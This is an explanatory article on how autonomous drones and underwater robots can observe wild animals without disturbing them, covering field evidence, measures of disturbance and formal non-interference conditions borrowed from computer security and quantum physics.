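# Non-disturbance constraints for autonomous observing systems

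## Why observing machines change what they observe

Biologists increasingly study wild animals with machines, such as drones over savanna herds, small submersibles over coral reefs, and aircraft that follow the signal of a radio collar. Many of these machines now steer themselves for part or all of a mission. A non-disturbance constraint requires such a machine to observe animals without changing the behaviour it records.

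Zebras at ease lift their heads now and then to scan for predators. When a drone approaches to film them grazing, they lift their heads more often and take alert stances, and if it keeps coming the whole herd may run. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings of seven drone missions over zebras, giraffes and wild horses. In four of them, the animals fled between 22 and 91 seconds after the first signs of raised vigilance. That part of the footage shows animals reacting to a drone, so a biologist studying how zebras graze cannot use it.

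The problem is worse when the biologist wants to measure vigilance itself. *kabr-tools* (2025), a software framework that turns drone video into behavioural records, includes a case study of Grevy's zebras in which individuals were less vigilant in larger groups. This fits an old idea in ecology that animals in a group share the work of looking out. But if a drone alarms a herd of three more than a herd of thirty, the same pattern would appear in the data even without any sharing. That may not have happened here, but the drone's video alone could not rule it out.

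### Observer effect and observer bias

An observer effect is a change in something caused by observing it. People produce observer effects as readily as machines do. *Habituation is not neutral or equal*, a paper on how wild animals tolerate the people who study them, cites reef fish that engaged in more cleaning when observed by video camera than by divers. It also cites bat-eared foxes that were more vigilant early in an observation session, even though they were already habituated. Repeated exposure to people had weakened the foxes' response but evidently not eliminated it.

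Observer bias is a different fault, in which the animal behaves as it would have anyway but the person misreads it. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, describe it as the data collector's beliefs influencing the recorded outcome. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, showed 81 students the same 62-second video of foraging pigeons, so the students' expectations could not affect the birds' behavior. Students who expected hungry birds recorded about 11.4 pecks a minute, and students who expected well-fed ones recorded about 4.1 fewer. Part of the gap probably came from which pigeons the students chose to watch. The result is also weaker than the researchers intended, because it appeared only when they sorted students by what they said they expected, not by the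 story each had been randomly given beforehand.

Observer bias and observer effects need different remedies. The standard remedy for observer bias is blind recording, in which the person scoring the behaviour does not know which treatment the animal received. Holman and colleagues compared 83 matched pairs of experiments in evolutionary biology and estimated that those without blinding reported effects about 27% larger. Blinding does not remove an observer effect. A scorer who does not know that a drone was overhead will count the raised heads correctly, but the count will still be wrong for undisturbed zebras.

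Roboticists use these terms more loosely. *Characterizing Wildlife Response to Biomimetic and Conventional Underwater Vehicles* (Pham, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses "observer bias" for fish changing their behaviour around a robot, which is an observer effect.

### Two costs

An observer effect can harm the animal, corrupt the data, or both. *Terrestrial mammalian wildlife responses to Unmanned Aerial Systems approaches* (Bennitt, Bartlam-Brooks and colleagues, 2019) cites cases of harm in which birds left their nests when a drone came near, occasionally letting predators take the eggs.

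The simplest data error is a wrong count. In *Measuring and Minimizing Disturbance of Marine Animals to Underwater Vehicles*, Cai, Jezequel and colleagues (2025) point out that a survey undercounts animals if the vehicle repels them and overcounts them if it attracts them. They drove an underwater robot past coral heads at three reef sites in the US Virgin Islands while fixed cameras watched the fish. At all three sites, the fish moved closer to the coral as the robot passed. The fixed cameras showed no significant change in the number of fish, but a camera on the robot could easily have missed those in crevices. A fish that swims a short way to shelter and comes out a minute later has probably suffered little, but a survey that causes this at every coral head has a serious problem. Serious disturbance can also leave the data accurate, as when a photograph gives an exact count of a herd one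 second before it stampedes.

More data will not necessarily fix an error caused by the observer's presence. *Intolerant baboons avoid observer proximity, creating biased inter-individual association patterns* describes a habituated group of chacma baboons whose members differed consistently in how close they would let a person come. The least tolerant animals kept away from the observer, which biased the record of which baboons associate with each other. A longer study using the same method would give more precise results with the same bias.

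Drones often disturb animals less than ground surveys, boats or crewed aircraft do, according to a review by Pedrazzi, Naik and colleagues (2025), *Advancing animal behaviour research using drone technology*. Pham and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a reef, where the number of fish in view fell by about three when either of two robots passed and by almost ten when a diver did. However, they had only four diver passes, all from a different day when there were about twice as many fish to begin with, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Comparing a machine with the method it replaces is useful for judging animal welfare, but judging the data requires a comparison with no observer at all. A drone that disturbs animals less than a boat does can still change their behaviour enough to distort the data.

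### How animals notice a machine

Animals often hear an observing machine before they see it. Bennitt and colleagues flew two quadcopter models at seven herbivore species in Botswana's Moremi Game Reserve, descending on them 103 times and approaching horizontally 120 times. Zebras became vigilant while the descending drone was still more than 100 metres up, and wildebeest did so when a drone approaching horizontally was about 150 metres away. A small drone is hard to see at such distances, so the researchers think the animals heard it. They add that it sounds like a swarm of bees, which large mammals have reason to avoid. Some giraffes stood alert until the drone had descended into their field of view and moved off only after looking straight at it. Perhaps they heard the drone but could not tell which way to go until they saw it.

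For other species, sight matters more, at least at first. Pedrazzi and colleagues describe an experiment on plateau pikas, small burrowing relatives of rabbits, which responded as they would to a predator when they could see a drone approaching but not when they could only hear it. West African green monkeys began reacting to the sound alone after their first few encounters. A quieter drone might therefore help a lot with one species and very little with another, and its benefit can change as animals learn what the noise means.

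Pham and colleagues have the most direct evidence that quietness alone does not prevent disturbance. They compared a robot driven by thrusters with one shaped like a sea turtle that swam with silicone flippers. At the closest point of a pass, the thruster robot's recorded sound amplitude was about three times the reef's background level, while the turtle's was barely above background. Yet an average of 3.1 fish left the camera's view around the thruster robot and 2.6 around the turtle, a difference well within chance. The study could have missed a real advantage for the turtle, because the microphones were uncalibrated, strong currents made the turtle hard to steer, and all of its passes came before any of the other robot's. The researchers also suspect that the turtle's black colour played a part, since from below it may have looked like a predator's shadow.

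Artificial light is another channel of disturbance, and it is hard to avoid because a camera in dark water needs lamps. Cai and colleagues cite work that measured deep-sea animals' responses to vehicle lights using echosounders, which locate animals by reflected sound. Moving water may also matter, because fish can feel it along their flanks, but the evidence is thin. *Collective responses of a large mackerel school* (2016) describes an experiment with two towed robotic fish and roughly 3,000 mackerel in a sea cage. The school responded to the robots' size and speed but not to the beating of their tails. A beating tail pushes water, so this is weak evidence against water movement as the main cue, at least for mackerel. A drone's rotors similarly push air downwards, though an animal would have to be close beneath to feel it.

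All these signals weaken with distance, but the image also gets worse, so a closer view usually carries more information and causes more disturbance. Cai and colleagues frame this as a trade-off between how far the vehicle can see and how far away the fish respond. A camera that can identify a fish from five metres can avoid disturbing it if the fish reacts at three, but not if those distances are reversed. At the reef where the response was strongest, passes below 1.6 metres drove the fish closest to shelter, and passes between 1.6 and 4.5 metres still had a milder effect. But the fish began to hide about three seconds earlier for the higher passes, perhaps because a higher vehicle is easier to see. These preliminary results suggest that more distance may not reduce every aspect of the disturbance.

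Better optics can reduce the conflict between getting a close view and leaving an animal undisturbed. Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues (2025) designed *CineWild*, a controller for filming drones that zooms in where a pilot might have flown closer. They tested its flight behaviour in simulation and used real hardware only to test the camera and the software that locates the animal, so it is not yet known whether the controller disturbs live animals less.

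### What autonomy adds

How much a fixed camera disturbs animals depends largely on where it is placed, but with a moving machine it depends on a series of decisions. *Ungulate responses and habituation to unmanned aerial vehicles in Africa's savanna* (van Vuuren, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2023) reports 397 drone passes over antelope and giraffes in Namibia, made to test whether the animals' reactions depended on species, altitude, number of passes, sound, type of drone and take-off distance. Someone chooses each of these except the species. On an autonomous drone, software makes several of those choices in flight, and research groups such as the doctoral network described in *WildDrone* (Lundquist, Afridi and colleagues) are working to let software make more of them.

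An autonomous system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has sensed. A drone's policy might take in recent video frames, its position and its battery level, and output a command such as "climb two metres" or "hold still". An engineer can write a policy by hand or use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to increase its total reward over time.

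Training therefore pushes a system towards whatever the reward measures. *Aerial Inspection Behaviors via RL-based Quadrotor Control for Under-canopy Forest Environments* (2026) gives a typical list of rewards for a drone that inspects trees: a small one for not crashing, and others for reaching the target position, slowing to a stop and facing the right way. None of them concerns animals, because inspecting trees did not require it. But if someone used the same rewards to train a drone to film zebras, it would score the same for hovering where the herd ignores it as for hovering where the herd flees.

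A system's reward can also explicitly include disturbance. *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (2025) describes a crop-protection drone that learns, in a simulation of farmland and deer, to balance field coverage, battery life and success at driving deer away. A monitoring drone has a different objective but needs much the same abilities, since it must also find animals and plan a path around them.

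Most observing systems fall between these cases, with an objective based on information gain. *TrackerBots* (2017) presents a drone that plans its own flights to locate radio-tagged animals, choosing paths by how much it expects them to improve its estimates of the animals' positions. It aims to find as many animals as possible in the least flying time. An information-based objective like this favours flying closer if that improves the estimates, and it penalises alarming an animal only if the alarm makes the animal harder to find.

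Designers can penalize a system for coming near what it observes, or they can impose a constraint, a limit the system must respect regardless of the reward for breaking it. CineWild uses both. The drone incurs a penalty once it is close enough that its noise might bother the animal, and the penalty grows as the drone approaches a minimum distance, though a good enough shot can outweigh it. The drone may not go closer than the minimum distance or enter the animal's field of view at close range.

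A drone can reliably keep its distance from an animal only if it knows where the animal is, and often it does not. Under this condition, called partial observation, the sensors reveal only some of what matters, and the system has to act on an estimate of the rest. *Online UAV Path Planning for Joint Detection and Tracking* (2018) describes this problem for radio-tagged wildlife. The drone's noise will scare the animals off at close range, but the drone does not know their exact positions and so cannot simply avoid them. *ConservationBots* (2023) makes the distance limit probabilistic. Its planner defines a cylinder around the drone and accepts a flight path only if the probability that each animal is outside the cylinder stays above a chosen bound.

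An animal's position is easier to estimate than whether it is disturbed, because a radio tag transmits evidence of position, while disturbance may produce much less evidence. Kline and colleagues propose using raised heads as a warning for the pilot, but Bennitt and colleagues, who recorded only obvious responses, caution that animals may also respond in less apparent ways. They cite black bears whose heart rates rose as drones flew over, including one that was hibernating.

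Anyone who wants a machine to observe animals without disturbing them still has to define which changes in the animal count, what to compare them with, and how large a change is acceptable. They also need someone who can tell whether the machine kept to that constraint, which is difficult when the main evidence is often a recording that the machine itself made.

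## What counts as disturbance

The simplest definition of disturbance is a departure of an animal or group from the state it would have been in without the observer. *Understanding the population consequences of disturbance* (Pirotta, Booth and colleagues, 2018) defines it a little more broadly, as a deviation in physiology or behaviour from the patterns that occur without predators or humans. The narrower definition works better for judging a drone, because a herd of zebras will be nervous anyway if lions are nearby, and the drone is responsible only for what it adds.

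Neither definition specifies which effects on animals to look at, and biologists look at four levels. The first is visible behaviour, such as a raised head, a change of pace or a sudden flight. The second is physiology, such as a faster heartbeat or a rise in stress hormones. The third is whether the animal survives and how many young it raises, and the fourth is the size of the population. Behaviour can change within a second, while a change in population size may take years to appear, so a drone's camera normally provides direct evidence only of behaviour.

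It matters which level a constraint applies to, because a change at one level often occurs without a change at the next, and vice versa.

### Behaviour and physiology

An animal can look calm while its body reacts, and some of the clearest evidence comes from four wild black bears in Minnesota. Mark Ditmer, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues gave the bears GPS collars and implanted heart monitors, flew a small quadcopter over them, and published the results in 2015. *The heart rates of black bears spike when drones fly overhead* (Akpan, 2015) reports that they made 18 five-minute flights, typically about 60 feet up, and that the bears' heart rates rose every time. In the most extreme case, the heart rate of a mother with cubs rose from 41 to 162 beats a minute. Yet only two of the flights dramatically changed how a bear moved.

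Akpan gives a typical recovery time of about ten minutes and a longest of three and a half hours, while Science News' *A UFO would stress out a bear* says recovery took no more than about half an hour. It adds that the bear whose heart rate reached 162 travelled nearly seven kilometres over the next 28 hours, into a neighbouring female's territory. This was one of the two visible reactions, but a five-minute drone video could have captured at most its beginning. The researchers knew about the rest because the bear wore a collar.

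The drone was not especially close to the bears. In MPR News' *Minnesota bear research finds drones, wildlife may not fly* (2015), the pilot says he would have had to fly closer to get good research video. The Wildlife Society reported larger heart-rate spikes when the drone was nearer and when the wind was high, perhaps because the bears could not hear it until it was overhead. If that is right, a fixed minimum distance would permit more disturbance on windy days.

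Four bears are a small sample, and bears that live among farms may not react like bears elsewhere, but the effect was large. *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus* (Ditmer, Werden and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment on captive bears, whose responses weakened over weeks of flights. It also puts the wild bears' maximum heart rate increases at between 47 and 123 beats a minute, so even the least responsive bear seems to have had at least one strong reaction.

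King penguins on the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, show a similar mismatch. When researchers flew a drone towards them, breeding adults showed no behavioural sign of stress, but their heart rates rose significantly. The relative increase was larger than in chicks, which did react visibly, so ranking the two groups by behaviour would have reversed their order by heart rate.

Physiological measures, like behavioural ones, can miss disturbance. Chinstrap penguin chicks on Deception Island, off Antarctica, became more vigilant when a drone flew 15 metres above them, yet their blood showed no significant change in the stress hormone corticosterone. The researchers had to catch the chicks to take the blood, and the stress of capture probably masked any smaller effect of the drone. Heart monitors avoid repeated capture, but implanting them is itself a disturbance, as Ditmer and colleagues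 acknowledge.

Physiological measures can also give conflicting results. Wascher, Arnold and Kotrschal (2022), in *Effects of severe anthropogenic disturbance on the heart rate and body temperature*, recorded both in 20 free-living greylag geese in Austria during New Year's Eve fireworks. In the first hour after midnight, their heart rates averaged nearly double the December figure. Heart rate was back to normal in the third hour, but body temperature stayed high until about five in the morning. Under a limit based on heart rate, the disturbance would therefore have ended hours earlier than under one based on temperature. The researchers had not recorded the birds' behaviour, so they could not separate the effect of fear from the effort of flying. Heart rate is much easier to interpret alongside a record of what the animal was doing.

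### From one animal to a population

A racing heart may do an animal no lasting harm. To work out when it does, biologists who study whales, seals and other marine mammals developed a framework called population consequences of disturbance, which Pirotta and colleagues review. It breaks the effect of a stressor, such as naval sonar, into steps. Exposure changes an animal's behaviour or physiology. This may affect its survival or breeding immediately, for example by exposing it to predators, or gradually, by wearing down its health, which most studies measure as stored energy. The combined changes in survival, breeding and growth across all exposed animals then alter the size of the population.

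Each step needs its own statistical or biological model, which New, Reed and colleagues (2026) call a transfer function in *Population Consequences of Physiological Responses to Stressors*. They describe the framework's first application, to southern elephant seals. Researchers used tracking data to estimate how much a female's fat changed over a feeding trip. They already knew that a mother's fat affects her pup's weight at weaning, which in turn affects the pup's chance of survival. They could then simulate how a change in the mothers' feeding would affect their pups.

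The shape of a transfer function helps explain why a change at one level may not carry through to the next. Where data are lacking, according to Pirotta and colleagues, modellers typically assume that the curve linking health to survival or breeding either levels off or has an S shape. A fat seal is on the flat part of such a curve, where a lost day of feeding barely changes its chances of surviving or breeding. A thin seal that behaves in exactly the same way and loses the same day may be on the steep part, where the loss could reduce those chances much more.

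Effects on individuals can also be weaker at the population level. The stressor may reach only a few animals, or the loss of some may leave more food and space for the rest. New and colleagues give the example of a population that declines and then breeds faster because it is less crowded.

Conversely, Pirotta and colleagues warn that the absence of an obvious behavioural response does not rule out an effect on the population. Suppose that people repeatedly approach two flocks of shorebirds. One flock has another good feeding ground nearby, so it flies off at once and loses little. The other has nowhere else to feed, so it stays and eats less while it watches the people. The second flock reacts less visibly but could easily raise fewer young.

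Some behaviours are better guides to these harms than others. *Are Behavioral Ecotoxicity Endpoints Relevant at the Population Level?* (2025), which concerns the effects of pollutants, ranks traits by how directly they affect survival and reproduction. Daily food intake ranks first, followed by foraging efficiency and defence against predators. Startle responses and the tendency to shoal rank last because their effects are indirect and depend on context. However, daily food intake takes a full day to measure, whereas a camera can record a startle response in seconds.

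The framework is not yet practical for deciding whether to allow a particular survey flight. According to Pirotta and colleagues, nobody had built a complete model entirely from measured data as of 2018. Researchers filled the gaps with assumptions, expert judgement and values from other species, and the effects they predicted were generally too small for ordinary population counts to detect in the short term. *Challenging 10 misconceptions in conservation physiology* (2026) still lists linking individual physiology to population outcomes as a pressing objective, though it describes the models as ready to extend to land animals.

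The framework does make clear that the right level depends on the purpose of the constraint. A conservation agency trying to protect a species has reason to care about startling a zebra mainly if it affects survival or breeding. Someone concerned with animal welfare may object to the fright itself. For a biologist recording how zebras graze, the level that matters is behaviour, even if the population is no worse off.

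### Scoring a herd's reaction

Field researchers usually have to rely on behaviour, because physiological data from wild animals are hard to obtain in real time. Afridi, Laporte‐Devylder and colleagues (2026), in *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise*, show what this involves. They flew drones over plains zebras in Kenya's Ol Pejeta Conservancy and scored each group's reaction from 0 to 5:

| Score | What the group does |
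|---|---|
| 0 | Grazes, stands or lies calmly |
| 1 | Lifts heads briefly, then carries on |
| 2 | Stays alert, watching the drone |
| 3 | Walks slowly away |
| 4 | Retreats together, trots or moves off quickly |
| 5 | Flees in panic |

They tested 13 flight configurations, once each. Eight used a single drone at heights from 30 to 75 metres. Five used two drones, the lower one at 20 to 60 metres and the other ten metres above it. In every configuration, the drones hovered over the group for up to a minute.

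Reactions to single drones scored from 0 to 3, and reactions to pairs scored from 3 to 5. The scores listed for each flight average 1.25 for single drones and 3.9 for pairs, although the paper's text gives 1.19 and 4.10. All these averages are only a rough guide, because the scale only ranks reactions. There is no reason to think that the step from grazing to glancing is the same size as the step from trotting to panic.

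The gap is large, but the number of drones may not explain all of it. Afridi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the heights of single and paired flights, that the second drone came in along a different path, and that paired flights averaged six minutes while single flights averaged three. They used only four groups of zebras, two for single drones and two for pairs. Each group experienced several flights in quick succession and in a fixed order of heights, so a reaction to one flight could have carried over to the next. One observer did all the scoring. Despite the paper's title, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of noise, because the zebras could see the drones as well as hear them.

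Height alone probably does not explain the difference. The highest-flying pair, at 60 and 70 metres, scored 3, while single drones at 60 and 75 metres scored between 0 and 2. When the researchers resampled their scores 20,000 times, pairs scored higher every time, so the gap does not depend on one or two odd flights. But resampling cannot remove a confound that affected all the flights.

The rule for assigning a score matters as much as the scale. A group received the score for the most intense behaviour that more than half its members sustained, so nearly half a herd could react strongly without affecting the result. On one flight, with a single drone at 75 metres, a mother moved her calf away and the group still scored 1. That score may describe the herd fairly, but it would be a bad measure for a study of mothers and young. A minority reaction can also spread. On the only flight that scored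 5, one animal's panic set the whole herd running.

Alarm can pass between species too. Afridi and colleagues suggest that zebras reacted more strongly when Thomson's gazelles were with them. Their list of flights gives this little support, since the group that scored 5 contained only zebras and the two flights with gazelles scored 1 and 4. On both of those flights, however, the gazelles reacted first and the zebras followed. A zebra that runs because a gazelle ran is still disturbed by the drone, because without the drone neither would have run. A drone that monitored only the zebras would detect this disturbance late.

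### Six measures of the same fish

Whether a group appears to react can also depend on which quantity a researcher measures. Pham and colleagues compared their turtle-like robot, thruster-driven robot and diver using six measures. They calculated these from the positions of fish, which software located in video from fixed cameras on the seabed.

Three of the measures are simple: the number of fish in view, their average height in the picture, and their average distance from a point on the main coral head, where fish may shelter. Another is how fast the centre of the whole group moves. Nearest-neighbour distance shows how tightly individual fish cluster. Spatial entropy shows how evenly the fish are spread over the picture. To calculate it, the researchers divided the picture into an 8 × 8 grid and found the share of fish, p, in each square. The entropy is

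H = −Σ p ln p,

which is low when the fish are bunched into a few squares and high when they are spread over many.

For each pass, they took the median of each measure near the start, middle and end, and calculated the change as

Δ = middle − ½(start + end).

The table gives the average changes. Those in bold would be unlikely to arise by chance if the passes had no effect (p < 0.05).

| Measure | Thruster robot (18 passes) | Turtle robot (17 passes) | Diver (4 passes) |
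|---|---|---|---|
| Fish in view | **−3.12** | **−2.56** | **−9.76** |
| Spatial entropy | **−0.46** | **−0.19** | **−0.85** |
| Height in picture (pixels) | **+37.58** | +0.67 | **+157.30** |
| Speed of group's centre (pixels per frame) | **+21.50** | +7.51 | +33.06 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | +47.80 | +15.07 | +35.80 |
| Distance to shelter | −3.46 | −18.72 | +42.06 |

Cai and colleagues had relied on distance to shelter when they found that fish moved towards the coral as a robot passed. Here that distance shows no trend for either robot or for the diver. Pham and colleagues noticed that the fish often fled upwards and outwards, away from the reef. If some fish flee towards the coral and others away from it, the average distance may hardly change. An engineer who required only that this distance stay constant would have approved both robots and the diver, even though fish visibly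 left the scene.

Fish count and spatial entropy look like better choices because they changed in all three cases, but they are not independent. If twelve fish each occupy a different square of the grid, the entropy is ln 12, or about 2.48. If three leave and the other nine stay still, the entropy falls to ln 9, or about 2.20. That drop of roughly 0.29 is more than half the drop measured for the thruster robot and larger than the drop for the turtle. Pham and colleagues interpret lower entropy as a sign that the fish drew together or sought refuge, but some of the measured drop could be due to there being fewer fish.

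A lower fish count is also ambiguous, because the missing fish may have swum away, hidden, or become harder for the software to find. The software did far worse on small fish than on large ones, and many very small fish stayed close to the coral. Pham and colleagues point out that hiding may be a response to disturbance, and they did not measure how much missed detections affected their results.

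An average change close to zero can hide a disturbance. When the turtle robot passed, the fish's average change in height was close to zero, but they kept rising during and after the pass and came down later. Comparing the middle of the observation period with its two ends cancelled out the rise.

The choice of measure also affects estimates of when the fish began to react. Biologists often use flight initiation distance, the distance between an approaching object and an animal when the animal starts to flee. Pham and colleagues had no distances, so they estimated how many seconds before the closest approach the reaction began. Fish counts give 22 seconds for the thruster robot, 15 for the turtle and 11 for the diver, while entropy gives 13, 7 and 12. The fish therefore reacted latest to the diver on one measure and to the turtle on the other. Neither ranking is very reliable, because seconds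 can substitute for metres only if all three moved at the same speed, and the diver's figures come from four passes.

A constraint could use several measures to cover hiding, rising and leaving, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26 per cent. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The biggest apparent difference between the two robots was in spatial entropy, with a p-value of 0.037 before correction and 0.22 after it. No difference between the robots was significant after correction, though the study was probably too small to detect a moderate one.

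### Hard cases

Vigilance is the easiest case to settle in principle, because only vigilance beyond the ordinary level counts as disturbance. But zebras lift their heads even when no drone is present, so a single video frame can't show which raised heads are extra. The same problem arises underwater. Between experiments at the reef Pham and colleagues studied, a shark swam through and the fish visibly responded on several of the measures. A program that treated every scattering of fish as a reaction to the robot would have wrongly counted this as disturbance by the robot.

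An animal may also come closer. Pham and colleagues cite tank experiments in which robots built to look like a fish species attracted real fish of that species. A curious fish may not be in distress, but it has stopped what it would otherwise have been doing, so by the definition it is disturbed. A rule that forbids only a fall in the fish count would allow any amount of attraction, so a constraint has to limit both increases and decreases.

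The definition also covers harmless glances, such as when a zebra looks up for a second and goes back to grazing. It seems better to call such a glance disturbance and decide separately how much to accept than to limit the definition to harmful changes, because even a harmless glance matters to a biologist who is counting glances. Repetition also matters, since a drone that causes one glance on a single flight may cause hundreds if it follows the herd all day. Pirotta and colleagues count the total duration and intensity of an animal's exposure.

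Disturbance is harder to judge in nesting birds, because a bird that leaves its eggs puts them at risk. *Heart rate responses provide an objective evaluation of human disturbance stimuli* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the heart rates of incubating penguins with a microphone inside a dummy egg. While placing the egg, they sorted the birds by temperament. The birds they called "frozen" stayed on the nest without aggression even when touched and lifted slightly. A rule based on whether birds flee would classify these birds as undisturbed, and a drone that chose its routes by that rule might spend more time over them than over birds free to leave.

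A motionless bird may be calm or frightened, and the two may look the same on video. Wascher and colleagues cite nesting penguins and albatrosses that used more energy when people approached, but also nesting American oystercatchers whose heart rates did not rise significantly in response to people, vehicles or aircraft. *A colonial-nesting seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys* reports that nesting eiders also showed no heart-rate response to a drone survey. To judge whether a motionless bird is more likely calm or frightened, someone would need heart-rate or similar data from comparable birds.

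## Non-interference as an exact condition

Once someone has decided which changes in an animal matter, they can define exactly what leaving it undisturbed means. Nobody can predict what a particular zebra would have done if the drone had stayed away, so an exact condition has to compare probabilities.

Let Y be the subject's course over some period, such as the times at which each zebra in a herd raises its head between ten and eleven in the morning. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of Y when no observer is present, and P₁ the distribution when the system follows its policy. Non-interference holds within a tolerance e if

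d(P₁, P₀) ≤ e,

where d measures the distance between two distributions. Each part of this definition involves a decision.

P₀ and P₁ describe the same herd in the same season and weather, and differ only in whether someone sends the system out. P₁ therefore includes the effects of everything that comes with the system, such as the truck that brings the crew. An idle drone and its crew can still disturb the herd, so this baseline differs from the one in some AI safety methods, which compare a system's effects with those of the system doing nothing. The condition also applies to the policy as a whole. If a drone retreats whenever the animals raise their heads, both their alarm and the calm that follows belong to P₁. Estimating P₀ is a separate problem, because any record of the animals requires some kind of observer.

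The choice of Y determines what the condition protects. Leaving detail out of Y can shrink the distance but never increase it, so a less detailed Y makes the condition easier to satisfy. If Y had included only the Minnesota bears' movements, most of the drone flights over them would have looked nearly harmless, but with heart rate included, none would have. An engineer who wants a drone approved therefore has an incentive to measure as little as possible.

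For the distance, a natural choice is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. When Y has a limited number of possible values y, it equals

½ Σ |P₁(y) − P₀(y)|.

A difference in averages is easier to estimate, but opposite reactions can cancel out, as they may have done with the reef fish's distance to shelter. Total variation would reflect those reactions, but it ignores how far apart the outcomes are, so a bird that moves one metre counts the same as one that moves a kilometre.

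The period also has to be long enough to include delayed effects, such as one bear's 28-hour journey after a five-minute flight.

### A worked example

Suppose that a bird takes off within a given ten-minute window with probability 0.04 when unobserved and 0.06 with a drone present. There are only two outcomes, so the total variation distance is

½(|0.06 − 0.04| + |0.94 − 0.96|) = 0.02.

A tolerance of 0.02 would barely permit this drone, even though it makes take-offs 50% more common. The distance also grows with the length of the observation. The table assumes that the windows are independent and that Y records whether the bird takes off in each one.

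| Observation | Windows | Expected take-offs, unobserved | Expected take-offs, with drone | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 8 hours | 48 | 1.92 | 2.88 | 0.25 |
| 80 hours | 480 | 19.2 | 28.8 | 0.69 |

Over eight hours, a take-off in three or more windows best distinguishes the two cases. The probability of this is about 0.30 without the drone and 0.56 with it.

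If a coin toss decided whether the drone flew, these distances would limit how well someone could guess the result from the record of take-offs alone. The best possible guess would be right 51 per cent of the time after one window, 63 per cent after eight hours and 84 per cent after 80 hours.

Multiplying 0.02 by the number of windows gives an upper limit on the total distance. For six windows the limit is 0.12, which is fairly close to the true figure, but for 48 it is 0.96, which is nearly useless. The limit holds even if the windows are not independent, as long as the distance within each window stays at or below 0.02 whatever happened in the earlier ones. A bird that becomes more nervous with each flight would break that condition.

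### Two ideas from computing

Computer security has a condition of much the same form. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted to state what it means for one group of users on a shared computer to have no effect on what another user sees. They modelled the computer as a machine that changes state with each command and shows each user some output. Take any sequence of commands, w, and delete every command that came from group G. The group does not interfere with user u if

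output to u after w = output to u after w with G's commands deleted,

and this has to be true for every possible w. Suppose that G can create, change and delete a certain file, which did not exist at the start. If G does not interfere with u, the machine will always tell u that there is no such file, whatever G has done.

If G is the drone and u is a zebra, deleting the drone's commands gives the unobserved case. The words "for every possible w" are worth keeping because a drone that zebras usually ignore, but that panics any herd with a newborn foal, might satisfy a condition averaged over all herds. It would fail one that had to hold for each kind of herd.

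Other parts of the idea carry over less well. Goguen and Meseguer required outputs to be identical. A programmer can sometimes prove this from a description of the machine, but nobody has such a description of a zebra. Their condition also concerns what reaches the user, whatever the user then does, so a drone that a zebra hears would fail it even if the zebra kept grazing as before. This stricter version is still useful, because if nothing from the drone reaches an animal's senses, nobody needs to predict how the animal would react. But it requires a complete list of the ways a drone can reach an animal's senses, and biologists do not have one.

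Goguen and Meseguer also thought that the security needs of a system's users had to come first, and that only the final step, verifying a model against a formal requirement, was purely mathematical. Similarly, a biologist cannot derive the choice of Y or e from a theorem.

A program that runs several processes at once may fail only if they act in a certain order. A debugger, the tool programmers use to inspect a running program, can change the timing of the processes and make the failure disappear. Gait (1985), in *A debugger for concurrent programs*, used the term "probe effect" for the possibility that a debugger masks such errors. Gait planted known errors in example programs and found that the debugger still located them despite the probe effect.

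This test required only that the errors of interest remain visible, not that the program run exactly as it would have without the debugger. In effect, Y was chosen to suit the purpose. An observer can also suppress events as well as cause them. If a drone keeps lions away, its footage will show an unusually peaceful herd. A biologist could imitate Gait's method by playing a recorded roar to zebras with and without a drone overhead and comparing their reactions, although the roar would disturb them too.

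A probe can also create a fault. An account on the website Fourmilab describes a computer that failed only when its front panel displayed one register, a small store inside the processor, because the display put a load on a weak component there. Maintenance staff displayed a different register during diagnostics, so the fault did not appear. Drone tests can miss a fault in the same way if the test flights use a different height, route or set of sensors from the real mission.

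### Measurement in physics

Physicists have thought hardest about whether a measurement can leave its object undisturbed. Leggett and Garg (1985), in *Quantum Mechanics versus Macroscopic Realism*, asked whether the magnetic flux in a small superconducting ring has a definite value when nobody measures it. They combined two assumptions. The first, macroscopic realism, is that the ring is always in one of its two distinct flux states. The second, non-invasive measurability, is that an experimenter can in principle determine the ring's state "with arbitrarily small perturbation" of its later behavior.

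Together, these assumptions limit what an experiment can find. Let Q be +1 for one state and −1 for the other, and consider its values at three times. The quantity

Q₁Q₂ + Q₁Q₃ + Q₂Q₃

is 3 if all three values agree and −1 otherwise, so its average cannot be below −1. In the experiment, each run includes measurements at only two of the three times, and the experimenter combines the averages from the three kinds of run. If the measurements change nothing, the combined figure must also be at least −1. Quantum mechanics predicts that it can fall to −1.5. A result below −1 therefore means that at least one assumption is false.

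Kofler and Brukner (2012), in *Condition for macroscopic realism beyond the Leggett-Garg inequalities*, proposed a more direct test, which they call no-signalling in time. It needs only two times. The statistics of a measurement B must be the same whether or not someone made an earlier measurement A:

P(B, with no earlier measurement) = Σ P(A, B),

where the sum is over all results of A. This is the condition at the start of the section with a tolerance of zero and with B as Y. None of the quantum theory carries over to zebras, which are either grazing or not whether anyone looks. The comparison of later statistics does.

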